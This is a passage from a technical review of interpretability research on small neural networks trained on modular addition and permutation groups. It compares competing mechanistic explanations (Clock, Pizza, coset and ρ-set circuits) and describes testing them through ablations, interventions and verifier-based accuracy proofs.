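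Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with a mixture of ordinary and constant attention, weighted by α and 1 − α. At a width of 128, the two measures showed a clear transition from Pizza to Clock as α increased. Wider networks switched at a higher α. They propose that attention can multiply one input by a function of the other, but matters less when the linear layers are wide. Some networks near the transition may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

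These results cover only networks that got every validation example right and whose first four principal components (the directions in which the embeddings vary most) were nearly pure waves. Only 34 percent of the accurate one-layer transformers and 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones met the second condition. Some that did not had embeddings that looked like lines or looping curves.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) shows that such loops appear when a plot pairs two components of different frequencies, such as 35 and 8. This explains the odd shapes, but probably not all the excluded networks, because Zhong and colleagues' filter checks each component separately and would have passed an embedding made of pure waves, whatever their frequencies.

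*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) takes up the point that periodicity is not enough. It examines a different kind of network, a diffusion model that receives images of classes a and b and generates an image of class a + b. The study looks for the products in the trigonometric formulas as well as the waves. It finds the separate waves in the self-attention layers and their products in a feed-forward layer, before that layer's nonlinear function.

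### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. Their starting point is the "simple neuron", whose pre-activation is a wave in a plus a wave in b, both of the same frequency f:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi f(a-s)}{n}+\cos\frac{2\pi f(b-t)}{n}$$

The neuron's output weights form a third wave of that frequency, which peaks at s + t.

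If f shares a factor with n, each wave is constant on cosets. With n = 66 and f = 11, the wave depends only on the remainder modulo 6. The number 67 is prime, so C_67 has no useful subgroups. But if f is still 11, adding 6 to a moves the wave by only 1/67 of a turn, because 11 × 6 = 66. The wave therefore takes nearly the same value at 0, ±6, ±12 and so on, until the small changes add up. McCracken and colleagues call any such run of equally spaced numbers an approximate coset.

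The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem algorithm is named after a classical result about exact cosets. Suppose a number modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first fact leaves thirteen candidates and the second leaves seven, but only 10 is on both lists. In the approximate version, each frequency gives higher scores to a run of candidates around the right answer. The spacing within the run differs between frequencies, so the right answer gets the highest total when the network adds up the scores.

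The definition of an approximate coset is very permissive. In the example modulo 67, the wave is positive on 33 of the 67 numbers, and all 33 count as one approximate coset. Any whole-number frequency gives a similar set. The theorem that simple neurons in the first layer activate only on approximate cosets therefore follows almost directly from the definition, which McCracken and colleagues credit for the proof's simplicity. Their substantive claim is that trained neurons are simple.

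McCracken and colleagues tested that claim by replacing the neurons of trained networks with fitted waves and checking whether accuracy stayed at 100 percent. They did this for transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, networks without attention) with one to four layers, using ten random seeds at each combination of learning rate and weight decay. At a large share of these combinations, all ten networks kept 100 percent accuracy. The waves fit first-layer neurons well in every architecture, and in one-layer networks the fit improved with width, up to 16,384 neurons. In deeper transformers, many neurons after the first layer also needed waves in a + b. In roughly a quarter of runs, a few neurons were exceptions that combined several frequencies.

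### How many frequencies a network needs

We can also estimate how many frequencies are enough for the algorithm. If a network uses m random frequencies with equal weight, the right answer scores m, and an answer d places away scores the sum of cos(2πfd/n) over the frequencies f. For each f, let x be the distance from fd/n to the nearest whole number. When x is small, cos(2πx) ≈ 1 − 2π²x², so if every x is small, the wrong answer scores lower than the right one by about 2π² times the sum of the x² terms.

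The shortfall is less than δm only if the m values of x, taken as a point in m-dimensional space, lie inside a small ball around the origin. The probability of this is roughly the ball's volume. Multiplying by n/2, for the possible distances d, bounds the chance that any wrong answer comes too close. If we want every wrong answer to fall short by more than δm with probability at least ρ, the estimate becomes

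$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

For n = 113, ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the numerator is 9.45 + 4.61 = 14.06 and the denominator is 3.45 − 1 = 2.45. The bound is 5.7, so six frequencies are enough. This is close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found, but the result depends heavily on δ, falling to three at δ = 0.01 and rising to seventeen at δ = 0.5. McCracken and colleagues say that it isn't clear which values of δ and ρ describe real networks. Although they call the result a theorem, its derivation uses several approximations, and the one for the cosine is poor when δ is large.

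The more useful prediction is the rate of growth. With ρ and δ fixed, raising n from 113 to 4,999 increases the estimate only from six to nine. McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs with moduli from 3 to 4,999 and transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013. The moduli included primes, powers of 2 and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fitted the number of learned frequencies very well.

The frequencies a network learns are only partly random. In the five-frequency network modulo 113, the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 48 percent below the correct one if the frequencies have equal weight. By a rough estimate, fewer than one in ten random sets of five would produce a gap that large. One network is weak evidence, but McCracken and colleagues found a similar pattern in 100,000 MLPs trained modulo 91, where networks that used frequency 2 were less likely to also use 1 or 4. They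 suggest that related frequencies tend to favour the same wrong answers.

In those networks, and in 100,000 others trained on addition modulo 89, each frequency appeared about as often as any other. The multiplication symmetry predicts this for 89 because it is prime. For a composite modulus, the symmetry does not determine how often one family of frequencies appears relative to another. Modulo 66, some frequencies that give exact cosets appeared more often than other frequencies in every architecture.

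The logarithmic rule fails for the simplest networks, MLPs with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, which learn all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found this for moduli from 59 to 66, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports all 11 frequencies in a 512-neuron network trained modulo 23.

Adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cuts the number of learned frequencies to a handful. The formula doesn't explain this drop, because it gives the number of frequencies that is enough, not the number that training will produce. The one-hot networks match the margin theorem, under which the best solution uses every frequency. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why the other networks learn so few frequencies.

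### One geometry or two

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and Pizza architectures learn the same algorithm. The researchers group a network's neurons by frequency and study the shape that each group's pre-activations form over all pairs (a, b).

For simple neurons, the shape depends on the phases of the two waves. If every neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs, its pre-activation is

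$$\cos(wa+\varphi)+\cos(wb+\varphi)=2\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right).$$

This depends only on the sum of the two embedded points, so the group's pre-activations fill a disc, as in the Pizza algorithm. If the two phases vary independently, the network keeps the two points separate, and the pre-activations form a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) in four dimensions.

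The architecture can determine which of these cases applies even before training starts. A network that adds the two embeddings has equal phases by construction. In the network of this kind studied by He et al., each neuron's output wave had twice the phase of its input wave. This follows from the formula, because the neuron responds to half the angle of a + b and its output has to double that angle.

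Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared 703 networks of each of four architectures on addition modulo 59: an MLP that adds the embeddings, an MLP that receives them side by side, and transformers with constant and with ordinary attention. The side-by-side MLPs produced tori, while the other three architectures mostly produced discs. The original Clock network, downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' published files, also produced a disc.

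Two principal components explained more than 99 percent of the variance in one frequency group of that network. A Clock could produce the same result, because its circle also lies in a plane. The points fill the disc instead of lying on its edge, which is better evidence against a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also counted the holes in the shapes automatically, which distinguishes a disc (no holes) from a circle (one loop) and a torus (two loops and an enclosed cavity).

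They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. The theorem alone doesn't support this, because its assumption of simple neurons rules out Clock neurons, which are waves in a + b before the ReLU. The evidence for the conclusion comes from measurements, and some measurements count against it. In transformers with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons contained a wave in a + b, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the attention layer there as a weak source of nonlinearity.

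How much the two transformers differ also depends on the measure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared architectures using a distance between distributions that is zero when the distributions coincide. For the inputs that activate each neuron most, this distance was 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer and 0.29 between the two kinds of MLP. For gradient symmetricity, the distances were 0.78 and 1.35. So the two transformers have nearly the same first-layer geometry but differ considerably in how their outputs respond to changes in the embeddings.

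This work also changes how the older measures should be interpreted. Side-by-side MLPs had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, which had been taken as signs of a Clock, even though these networks have no attention layer in which to multiply. High distance irrelevance is still evidence against a Pizza, but it can't show that a network multiplies in its attention layer.

### What the common description adds

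The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem gives at least one new, testable prediction, that the number of frequencies grows logarithmically with n. Growth in proportion to n in a network with trainable embeddings would refute it. Most of the rest redescribes single-frequency neurons at a coarser level. The theorem applies equally to discs and tori, so it can't predict which one an architecture will learn. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group, but they tested only cyclic groups.

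Even a complete account of the frequencies would not determine how many neurons the network uses. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) changed only how training distributed its error signal across neurons. In a layer of 256 neurons, the effective number in use rose from about 154 to 254. The network kept the same Fourier algorithm, and its test accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

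Whether a network forms a disc or a torus also predicts where it is likely to make errors. A disc network is most at risk on sums whose inputs lie nearly opposite each other on the circles that matter most, and damaging one circle should cause errors at particular values of a − b. A torus network should have no such weakness. Experiments that kept only one circle confirmed the prediction for constant attention. But they found no such weakness in the ordinary-attention network, even though its first layer also forms a disc, so the shape of the first layer doesn't determine how the whole network behaves.

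## Permutation groups: three explanations of the same networks

Researchers disagree about how a network uses its circles for modular addition. Three teams also proposed different algorithms for S_5, the group of all 120 reorderings of five objects, after studying networks of nearly the same design. The three accounts describe the same Fourier structure but differ on what the hidden layer does with it. One worked example shows how closely the algorithms are related.

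In what follows, a permutation g sends object j to position g(j), and ab means first b, then a.

### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm with three steps, which works for any group and any irrep ρ that gives different elements different matrices:

1. The embeddings convert a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
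3. The unembedding stores ρ(c⁻¹) for each candidate answer c. It computes the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the character χ(abc⁻¹) and is highest when c = ab.

A network can do this for several irreps at once and add up the results.

In the main S_5 network of Chughtai and colleagues, the logits correlate with the sign and standard characters at 0.509 and 0.767, and the two characters together account for about 85 percent of the logit variance. The standard irrep accounts for 93 percent of each input embedding and the sign irrep for 7 percent. In the unembedding, the standard irrep accounts for 84.5 percent and the sign irrep for 9.6 percent, while 6 percent is in neither.

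Each active hidden neuron also used only one irrep. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used the standard irrep, seven used sign, and two were always off. Chughtai and colleagues recovered the standard irrep's matrices ρ(ab) by projecting the activations onto functions of the product ab, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. The same procedure failed for irreps the network had not learned.

This account is incomplete at step 2. For the sign irrep, Chughtai and colleagues wrote out the neurons that do the multiplication. For the standard irrep, they gave only a recipe that multiplies two numbers from the set −1, 0 and 1 using four ReLUs. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 such products, so the recipe would need 256 neurons, but the network had 119. They supposed that the network uses a more efficient method, but did not identify one.

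### Detecting cosets

Stander and colleagues looked for these matrix products in their own networks and found them only for the sign irrep. They found instead that most neurons respond to cosets.

Their main example is a neuron that tests whether ab sends object 5 to position 1. Its left function depends only on which position a moves to position 1, so it is constant on the right cosets of H₁, the subgroup that fixes object 1. Its right function depends only on where b sends object 5, so it is constant on the left cosets of H₅.

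| Position k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left value, if a moves position k to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value, if b sends object 5 to position k | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose b sends object 5 to position 2, so the right value is −2. If a then moves position 2 to position 1, the left value is 2 and the sum is 0. The two values cancel exactly when the positions match, which is when ab sends object 5 to position 1.

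If a instead leaves position 1 alone, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2 and the neuron is active. Its output weights are lower for the 24 permutations that send object 5 to position 1, so its activity lowers those answers' scores relative to the others. With 25 neurons like this, one for each combination of object and position, a network can rule out every answer except the right one.

A single neuron is an unreliable test, though. If a moves position 4 to position 1, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4, and ReLU turns it into 0 although ab does not send object 5 to position 1. Of the 25 equally likely combinations, five cancel, ten give a positive sum and ten give a negative one, so the neuron outputs 0 in 15 cases when it should do so in only five. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active in the ten negative cases. The two outputs add up to the absolute value of the sum, which is zero only for the right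 coset. The result still isn't binary, because the other values range from 2 to 8. Stander and colleagues say that networks make up for the lost information with extra neurons that assign different values to the same cosets.

They trained 128 networks on S_5 and 100 on S_6. Over 99.2 percent of the neurons had a coset concentration score C_H below 1, and most of those scored below 10⁻⁶. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with −0.002 for neurons with different subgroups of the same kind, such as H₁ and H₂. If the networks were multiplying matrices, there would be no reason to expect either result, since most mixtures of the 16 matrix entries are not constant on the cosets of a large subgroup.

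The coset account also has a gap. Functions that are constant on the cosets of D₁₀, the symmetries of a pentagon, can mix three nontrivial irreps. But the trained D₁₀ neurons each used only one of the two 5-dimensional irreps, and which one depended on the run. Stander and colleagues treat this as evidence against the matrix account, because neurons that do the same job belong to different irreps. They also say they can't explain why each neuron uses only one irrep, and suggest that the margin argument of Morwani and colleagues may explain it.

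### Why counting cosets gives a character

The correlation between logits and characters seems to favour matrix multiplication, but perfect coset detectors would produce it too. There are 25 sets of the form "all permutations that send object j to position i", and every permutation belongs to five of them. The permutations ab and c share one such set for each object that they send to the same position. That number is the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, up to a relabelling of the objects, and the standard character is this number minus one. Therefore

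$$\text{number of shared cosets}=\chi_{\text{standard}}(abc^{-1})+1.$$

A network that scores each answer by counting shared cosets has the same logits, up to a constant, as one that multiplies matrices of the standard irreducible representation.

Stander and colleagues prove a result of this kind for subgroups whose cosets involve only one nontrivial irrep. In S_5, these are the subgroup that fixes one object (the standard irrep), F₂₀ (a 5-dimensional irrep) and the even permutations (the sign irrep).

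The argument extends to any subgroup H if we count over all its conjugates, the subgroups gHg⁻¹. The permutations ab and c lie in the same left coset of a conjugate exactly when that conjugate contains (ab)⁻¹c. The number of conjugates that contain an element x is the same for kxk⁻¹ as for x, so it is a weighted sum of characters. A network could therefore count cosets of any kind, and researchers who looked only at its logits would find characters.

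The hidden layer doesn't distinguish the coset explanation from the irrep explanation either. Twenty-five perfect coset detectors record where ab sends each object, which gives the permutation matrix of ab. That matrix contains the standard irrep's matrix ρ(ab).

### Neurons as projections of a ρ-set

Wu and colleagues started from the premise that each neuron's functions belong to one irrep, and asked which combinations of matrix entries the neurons use. For groups like S_5, whose irreps are all real, they found that every left function had the very restricted form p^⊤ρ(a)v, with just one vector on each side of the matrix.

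The vectors p came from a ρ-set, a finite set of vectors that the matrices of ρ permute among themselves. For the standard irrep of S_5, the smallest useful ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one per object. In three dimensions, where ρ-sets are easier to picture, Wu and colleagues found that the networks' ρ-sets were the corners of a tetrahedron for S_4 and of an icosahedron for A_5, the group of even permutations of five objects.

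For a ρ-set P, their algorithm is:

1. Each neuron has a pair of vectors p and q from P. All the neurons share the same vector v.
2. The neuron adds p^⊤ρ(a)v and −v^⊤ρ(b)q, and applies ReLU.
3. Its output weight for the answer c is −p^⊤ρ(c)q.

Adding up all the pairs gives

$$\text{logit}(c)=-\sum_{p,q\in P}p^\top\rho(c)\,q\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(p^\top\rho(a)v-v^\top\rho(b)q\big).$$

To show that this respects the left and right shifts, let p′ = ρ(a)⁻¹p and q′ = ρ(b)q. The matrices of ρ only permute P, so as p and q run through all the pairs, p′ and q′ do too. We can take the matrices to be orthogonal, so ρ(a)^⊤ρ(a) is the identity, and a and b disappear from inside the ReLU:

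$$\text{logit}(c)=-\sum_{p',q'\in P}p'^\top\rho(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,q'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v^\top(p'-q')\big)$$

The logit now depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the function is bi-equivariant. The substitution requires every pair to be present and v to be the same for all of them. The sign irrep needs fewer neurons. If s and t are the signs of a and b, two neurons compute |s − t|, and an output bias helps convert this to the product st, since st = 1 − |s − t|.

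For the standard irrep, the vector v can be written as five numbers, v₁ to v₅, that add up to zero. For the pair p_i and q = p_j, the left function is v_k, where k is the position that a moves to position i. The right function is −v_k, where k is the position to which b sends object j. Setting v = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), i = 1 and j = 5 gives exactly the coset neuron in the table above.

The formula also gives the logits of the whole circuit. Writing w for a⁻¹cb⁻¹, and K for a constant,

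$$\text{logit}(c)=K-\sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{w(k)}-v_k\big).$$

The penalty is zero for the right answer, because w is then the identity. For a wrong answer, w moves some of the numbers. If all five numbers are different, some of the changes v_{w(k)} − v_k are nonzero, and since they add up to zero, at least one must be positive. This makes the penalty positive, so the right answer always has the lowest penalty. This fills the gap in step 2 of the matrix account with 25 neurons and no general-purpose multiplication.

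*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, uses a sketch for S_3 to contrast the last two accounts. In the coset algorithm, different neurons filter out different wrong answers. In the ρ-set algorithm, the neurons form a boundary between the right answer and all the wrong ones, and changing the inputs moves this boundary.

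Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S_5 and found by inspection that 45 did not fit this description, either because v differed between neurons or because some pairs were missing. Networks with a varying v tended to have larger weights and a higher loss, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. The description also failed for 48 percent of the networks trained on S_4 and 78 percent of those trained on A_5. Yet in all the networks they examined, each neuron used a single irrep and was constant on cosets, so those two properties together don't guarantee the full circuit.

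For one function of one neuron, however, the two properties together are nearly equivalent to the third. Wu and colleagues prove that a function that belongs to a single irrep and is constant on the cosets of a nontrivial subgroup must have the form v^⊤ρ(g)p, with p from a ρ-set, and the converse follows immediately.

As stated, the result is slightly too strong. A counterexample is a function of g that adds two numbers, one depending on where g sends object 3 and the other on where it sends object 4. If both sets of numbers average to zero, the function belongs to the standard irrep and is constant on the left cosets of the subgroup that fixes both objects, but it generally needs two vectors p, not one. The proof works if the irrep occurs only once in the permutation representation on the subgroup's cosets, as it does for the subgroup that fixes one object and for F₂₀.

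### One neuron, three sets of evidence

We can also compare the example neuron with measurements that Chughtai and colleagues made before anyone proposed the other two accounts. They split the variance of the standard neurons' activations into one part that depends on a, one on b, one on ab, and a remainder. We can calculate the same split for the example neuron because its activation depends on only 25 equally likely combinations.

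| Part of the activation | Calculated for the example neuron | Measured by Chughtai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on a | 38.8% | 39.6% |
| Depends on b | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| Depends on ab | 11.8% | 11.3% |
| Remainder | 10.6% | 12.1% |

The first two rows are weak evidence, since almost any ReLU neuron that adds two equally large functions would have shares near 40 percent. The third row is more informative, because the share for ab would be only about 1 percent, by a rough estimate, if the neuron's two functions were random members of the standard irrep. For S_6, the same calculation with six evenly spaced numbers gives 9.6 percent. The average over four S_6 networks was 9.0 percent, although this includes all their neurons, not only the standard ones.

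The part of the neuron's activation that depends on ab is its average over all input pairs with the same product. If ab sends object 5 to position 1, the two values always cancel and the average is 0. For every other product, the average is 2. The averaged neuron is therefore a perfect coset detector and, apart from scale and a constant, an entry of the permutation matrix of ab. A researcher who projects the hidden layer onto functions of ab will recover the matrices ρ(ab) from 25 such neurons, even though each neuron only compares two numbers.

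One symmetry signature fit three mechanisms because a network of ρ-set neurons contains the irreps in the weights, the matrices in the hidden layer, the characters in the logits, and the cosets. Chughtai and colleagues measured the irreps, matrices and characters correctly, but their measurements did not show how the ReLUs combine the two inputs. That required looking at individual neurons, and then at how the neurons fit together.

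### Moving a factor between the inputs

The middle shift, which replaces a with ak⁻¹ and b with kb, leaves the logits unchanged if the logits are pure characters. Neither Wu and colleagues nor the other two teams report testing this shift on their networks, so the predictions here are derived from the formulas.

Matrix multiplication and perfect coset counting both produce pure characters, so the test can't tell them apart. A ρ-set circuit generally fails the test, because the shift turns w into kwk⁻¹ and the circuit's penalty depends on which of the five numbers w exchanges.

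With v = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), the logit simplifies to

$$\text{logit}(c)=8-\sum_k |w(k)-k|.$$

Statisticians call this sum Spearman's footrule, a measure of how much two rankings disagree. If both inputs are the identity and the wrong answer is c = (1 2), then w = (1 2), the sum is 2 and the logit is 6. Applying the middle shift with k = (2 5) changes both inputs to (2 5). Their product is still the identity, but w becomes (1 5), the sum rises to 8, and the logit of the same wrong answer falls to 0.

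The same difference shows up, without any shifting, in which wrong answers tie. The ten answers one swap away from the right one would all tie under a character, but in this circuit four of them score 6, three score 4, two score 2 and one scores 0. Some answers a three-cycle away score 4, higher than some answers one swap away, which cannot happen under the standard character.

For a whole network, we can average the shift error E defined earlier over all 120 middle shifts. The average is 0 for pure characters. It is 0.47 for the circuit with evenly spaced numbers, because the standard character explains only 53 percent of the variance in that circuit's logits. No choice of five numbers raises that share above 57 percent, so the average error is at least 0.43 for a complete circuit with 25 pairs and a single v.

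The correlations that Chughtai and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of how their main network would do. The sign character explains 25.9 percent of the network's logit variance, which leaves at most 74.1 percent for the standard irrep. The standard character explains 58.8 percent of the total variance, which is at least 79 percent of the standard irrep's share. The average error for the standard irrep is therefore at most 0.21, which is too low for a single circuit of this kind.

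The reported rank of the embedding supports the same conclusion. If all the neurons share one v, the standard neurons use only one column's worth of the standard matrix, so the rank would be 5 with the sign irrep included, but Chughtai and colleagues reported 17. That number may be the dimension of the space available to the two irreps rather than a measured rank, but the correlations don't depend on it.

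Their network probably contains ρ-set neurons with several different vectors v. Neurons that test for the same coset with different values have the same average response to each product, up to scale, but different remainders. When the network adds these neurons up, the remainders partly cancel, and the logits move closer to a character. This matches the extra neurons that Stander and colleagues described, and 119 standard neurons for 25 cosets would allow four or five per coset. If so, the network departs from the single-v circuit because mixing several vectors brings its logits closer to full symmetry, not because it learned a poor solution.

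The 55 networks that fit Wu and colleagues' description would be a cleaner test. If one of these networks uses the five-vector ρ-set, the standard part of its logits should have an average middle-shift error of at least 0.43 and a left embedding of rank 4. An error near zero would count against the single-v circuit, even if every neuron had passed the tests for irreps and cosets.

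## Testing an explanation by intervention and by proof

Measurements of a trained network can fit several explanations at once, as happened with the three accounts of the S_5 networks. Researchers can test an explanation more rigorously by changing the network and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted, or by using the explanation to prove how accurate the network must be.

### Removing and keeping components

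An ablation removes part of a network's computation. If an explanation is right, removing the components it includes should destroy performance, and removing everything else should do little harm. Chughtai and colleagues ran both ablations on their main S_5 network. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 120 answers gives a loss of ln 120 ≈ 4.79.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
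| Remove the standard irrep's product term, ρ(ab), from the hidden layer | 7.55 |
| Remove the sign irrep's product term from the hidden layer | 0.0009 |
| Replace the hidden neurons with the entries of ρ(ab) | 7.00 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the 6 percent of the output weights that lies outside both irreps | 4.80 |

The network clearly needs the standard irrep's product term. Without the sign term, the loss rises almost 400-fold, but the network still gives the right answer a probability of about 99.9 percent because the standard irrep is enough on its own.

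Removing the parts that depend only on a or only on b did not change the loss, although they account for far more of the standard neurons' variance than the product term does. The share of variance a component explains is therefore a poor guide to its importance.

These ablations can't show that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, because removing ρ(ab) would ruin a coset network too.

The fall in loss in the fourth row is even weaker evidence, because some fall was almost guaranteed. Chughtai and colleagues saw the same 70 percent reduction when they replaced the logits with the best-fitting combination of the two characters. In this network, that replacement averages the logits over all left, right and middle shifts. Loss is a convex function of the logits, so whatever mechanism the network uses, the loss of the averaged logits can't exceed the average loss over the full multiplication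 table. In the 25-neuron circuit with v = (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), for example, averaging raises the correct answer's smallest lead from 2 to 4, although the circuit never multiplies matrices.

By the same argument, averaging over symmetries can't raise the loss, so any increase must have another cause. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the test on seven groups, with four networks for each combination of group and architecture. Keeping only the predicted terms lowered the average loss for S_5, S_6 and A_5. However, it raised the loss from 0.000016 to 0.0069 for one-hidden-layer networks trained on C_113, and from 0.00000017 to 0.255 for transformers trained on C_118. In those two cases, the restriction probably also discarded frequencies that the networks needed.

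Stander and colleagues removed whole neurons instead. In 126 of 128 S_5 networks, removing every neuron with a coset concentration score of 1 or more did not change accuracy, but this removed only about one neuron per network. With a threshold of 10⁻⁷, the median network lost 42 of its 128 neurons and still had perfect accuracy, while accuracy collapsed in many others. This is better evidence of how many spare neurons a network has than of the role of cosets, because a neuron that scores 10⁻⁶ is already almost perfectly constant on cosets.

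### Interventions that two mechanisms survive

Stander and colleagues also made changes whose effects they could predict from the coset account. Wu and colleagues later made the same changes to networks trained on C_53. C_53 has no useful subgroups because 53 is prime, so these networks can't use the coset algorithm. Both teams averaged over 128 networks.

| Change | S_5 accuracy | S_5 loss | C_53 accuracy | C_53 loss |
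|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap the left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Flip the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Flip the sign of the right embedding | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Use the absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
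| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

Every change has the same kind of effect on both groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that such interventions can be strong evidence against an explanation but only weak evidence for it. C_53 may be an imperfect control if approximate cosets count, but the formulas show that most of these results don't depend on cosets of any kind.

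In the coset account, flipping both signs is harmless because the left and right values still cancel when they should. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value helps because a neuron can then respond to negative sums as well as positive ones. But both results also follow from the identity ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. The x part adds one term that depends on a and c and another that depends on b and c, so it carries no information about the product. In the ρ-set circuit these terms sum to zero, so flipping both signs leaves the logits unchanged and using the absolute value exactly doubles them.

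We can check the doubling against the reported loss. If the ten answers one swap away from the right one account for nearly all the loss and have equal logits, doubling the logits should reduce a loss of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to about (1.97 × 10⁻⁶)²/10 = 3.9 × 10⁻¹³. The reported value is 3.69 × 10⁻¹³, although agreement this close is partly luck, since both figures are averages over many networks.

Flipping one sign makes the network do worse than random guessing, which would get 0.8 percent of S_5 products right. In the ρ-set circuit, with w = a⁻¹cb⁻¹, the logit becomes a constant minus half the sum of |v_{w(k)} + v_k|. That sum is largest when w is the identity, so the right answer gets the lowest score. In a modular addition network, the flip turns the cosine of half the angle into a sine and reverses the sign of cos ω(a + b − c), where ω is the angular frequency, so the right answer again gets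 the lowest score.

The embedding swap is the least informative change. The two embeddings use different, arbitrary coordinates, so feeding one into weights trained for the other disrupts the computation even when the group is commutative. A cleaner version would exchange each neuron's functions l_i and r_i. An accurate S_5 network would then output ba instead of ab, which is correct only for the 5.8 percent of pairs that commute. But this prediction follows from the task alone, so even the cleaner version can't test a proposed mechanism.

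A more demanding intervention replaces the trained weights with the ones an explanation prescribes, so the explanation has to specify every weight and how the neurons fit together. Wu and colleagues did this for the S_5 networks that fit their ρ-set description, and the loss fell in every case.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed judging an explanation by the guarantee it makes possible. They write a program, called a verifier, that reads a network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. The bound is valid but useless, or "vacuous", if the verifier always returns 0, and exact but slow to compute if it tries every input. A good explanation should let a verifier prove a high bound in less time than trying every input.

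Wu and colleagues built such a verifier for group networks. It also reads a description of the network that labels each neuron with an irrep, a ρ-set and its vectors, and checks that this description is consistent. A false description can lower the bound but can't make it invalid. The proof has four steps:

1. **Build an ideal network.** The verifier constructs new weights that follow the ρ-set description exactly.
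2. **Find its margin.** The margin M is the right answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit in the ideal network.
3. **Bound the distance to the real network.** For each input pair, the verifier computes an upper limit D on how much of the right answer's lead the real network could lose compared with the ideal one.
4. **Count the safe pairs.** If M is greater than D, the real network must be right. The share of such pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

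If L is the real network's logit and L̃ the ideal one's, then for any wrong answer c:

$$L(ab)-L(c)\;\ge\;M-\big(\tilde L(ab)-L(ab)\big)-\big|\tilde L(c)-L(c)\big|\;\ge\;M-D$$

For example, if the ideal network's margin is 2 and no logit differs by more than 0.9 between the two networks, the real network's margin is at least 0.2.

Symmetry reduces the computation needed for the second step. The ideal network is bi-equivariant, so its logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹. As c runs through the 120 elements of S_5, so does a⁻¹cb⁻¹, and the right answer always gives the identity. Every input therefore produces the same 120 logits in a different order, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs and can be found with one forward pass.

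The third step can't use this shortcut, because the real network is only approximately symmetric. Comparing every logit would take as long as brute force. Instead, the verifier computes the hidden activations for each pair and uses an inequality to bound how much any difference in activations or output weights could change a logit. With m neurons, this reduces the number of operations from the order of m|G|³ to m|G|². For S_5 this is a 120-fold reduction, but the measured saving was much smaller. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force.

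Neither time includes the time spent finding the explanation. Wu and colleagues describe the step that sorts neurons into ρ-sets as fragile. They ran it several times per network and kept the description that gave the highest bound. Every attempt gives a valid bound, so choosing the best one is acceptable here, though it would be suspect in most experiments.

### The networks that got no guarantee

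The verifier guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 S_5 networks that Wu and colleagues trained. The average bound was 50.4 percent over all 100 networks and 91.7 percent over the 55 that fit the ρ-set description, so the bounds for the 45 that did not fit it averaged close to zero. Brute-force evaluation gave an average accuracy of 100 percent, so the networks with low bounds had learned the task just as well.

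These are the networks where v varies or pairs of ρ-set vectors are missing, so the substitution that proves bi-equivariance fails. The margin may then differ between input pairs, so one forward pass isn't enough.

When Wu and colleagues attempted the proof, they discovered that their explanation was incomplete. The tests for irreps and cosets would not have revealed this. The failures also gave them clues about what the networks do instead. When v varied, its values still lay in a plane. When pairs were missing, the remaining neurons may approximate the full sum, as a few sample points approximate an integral.

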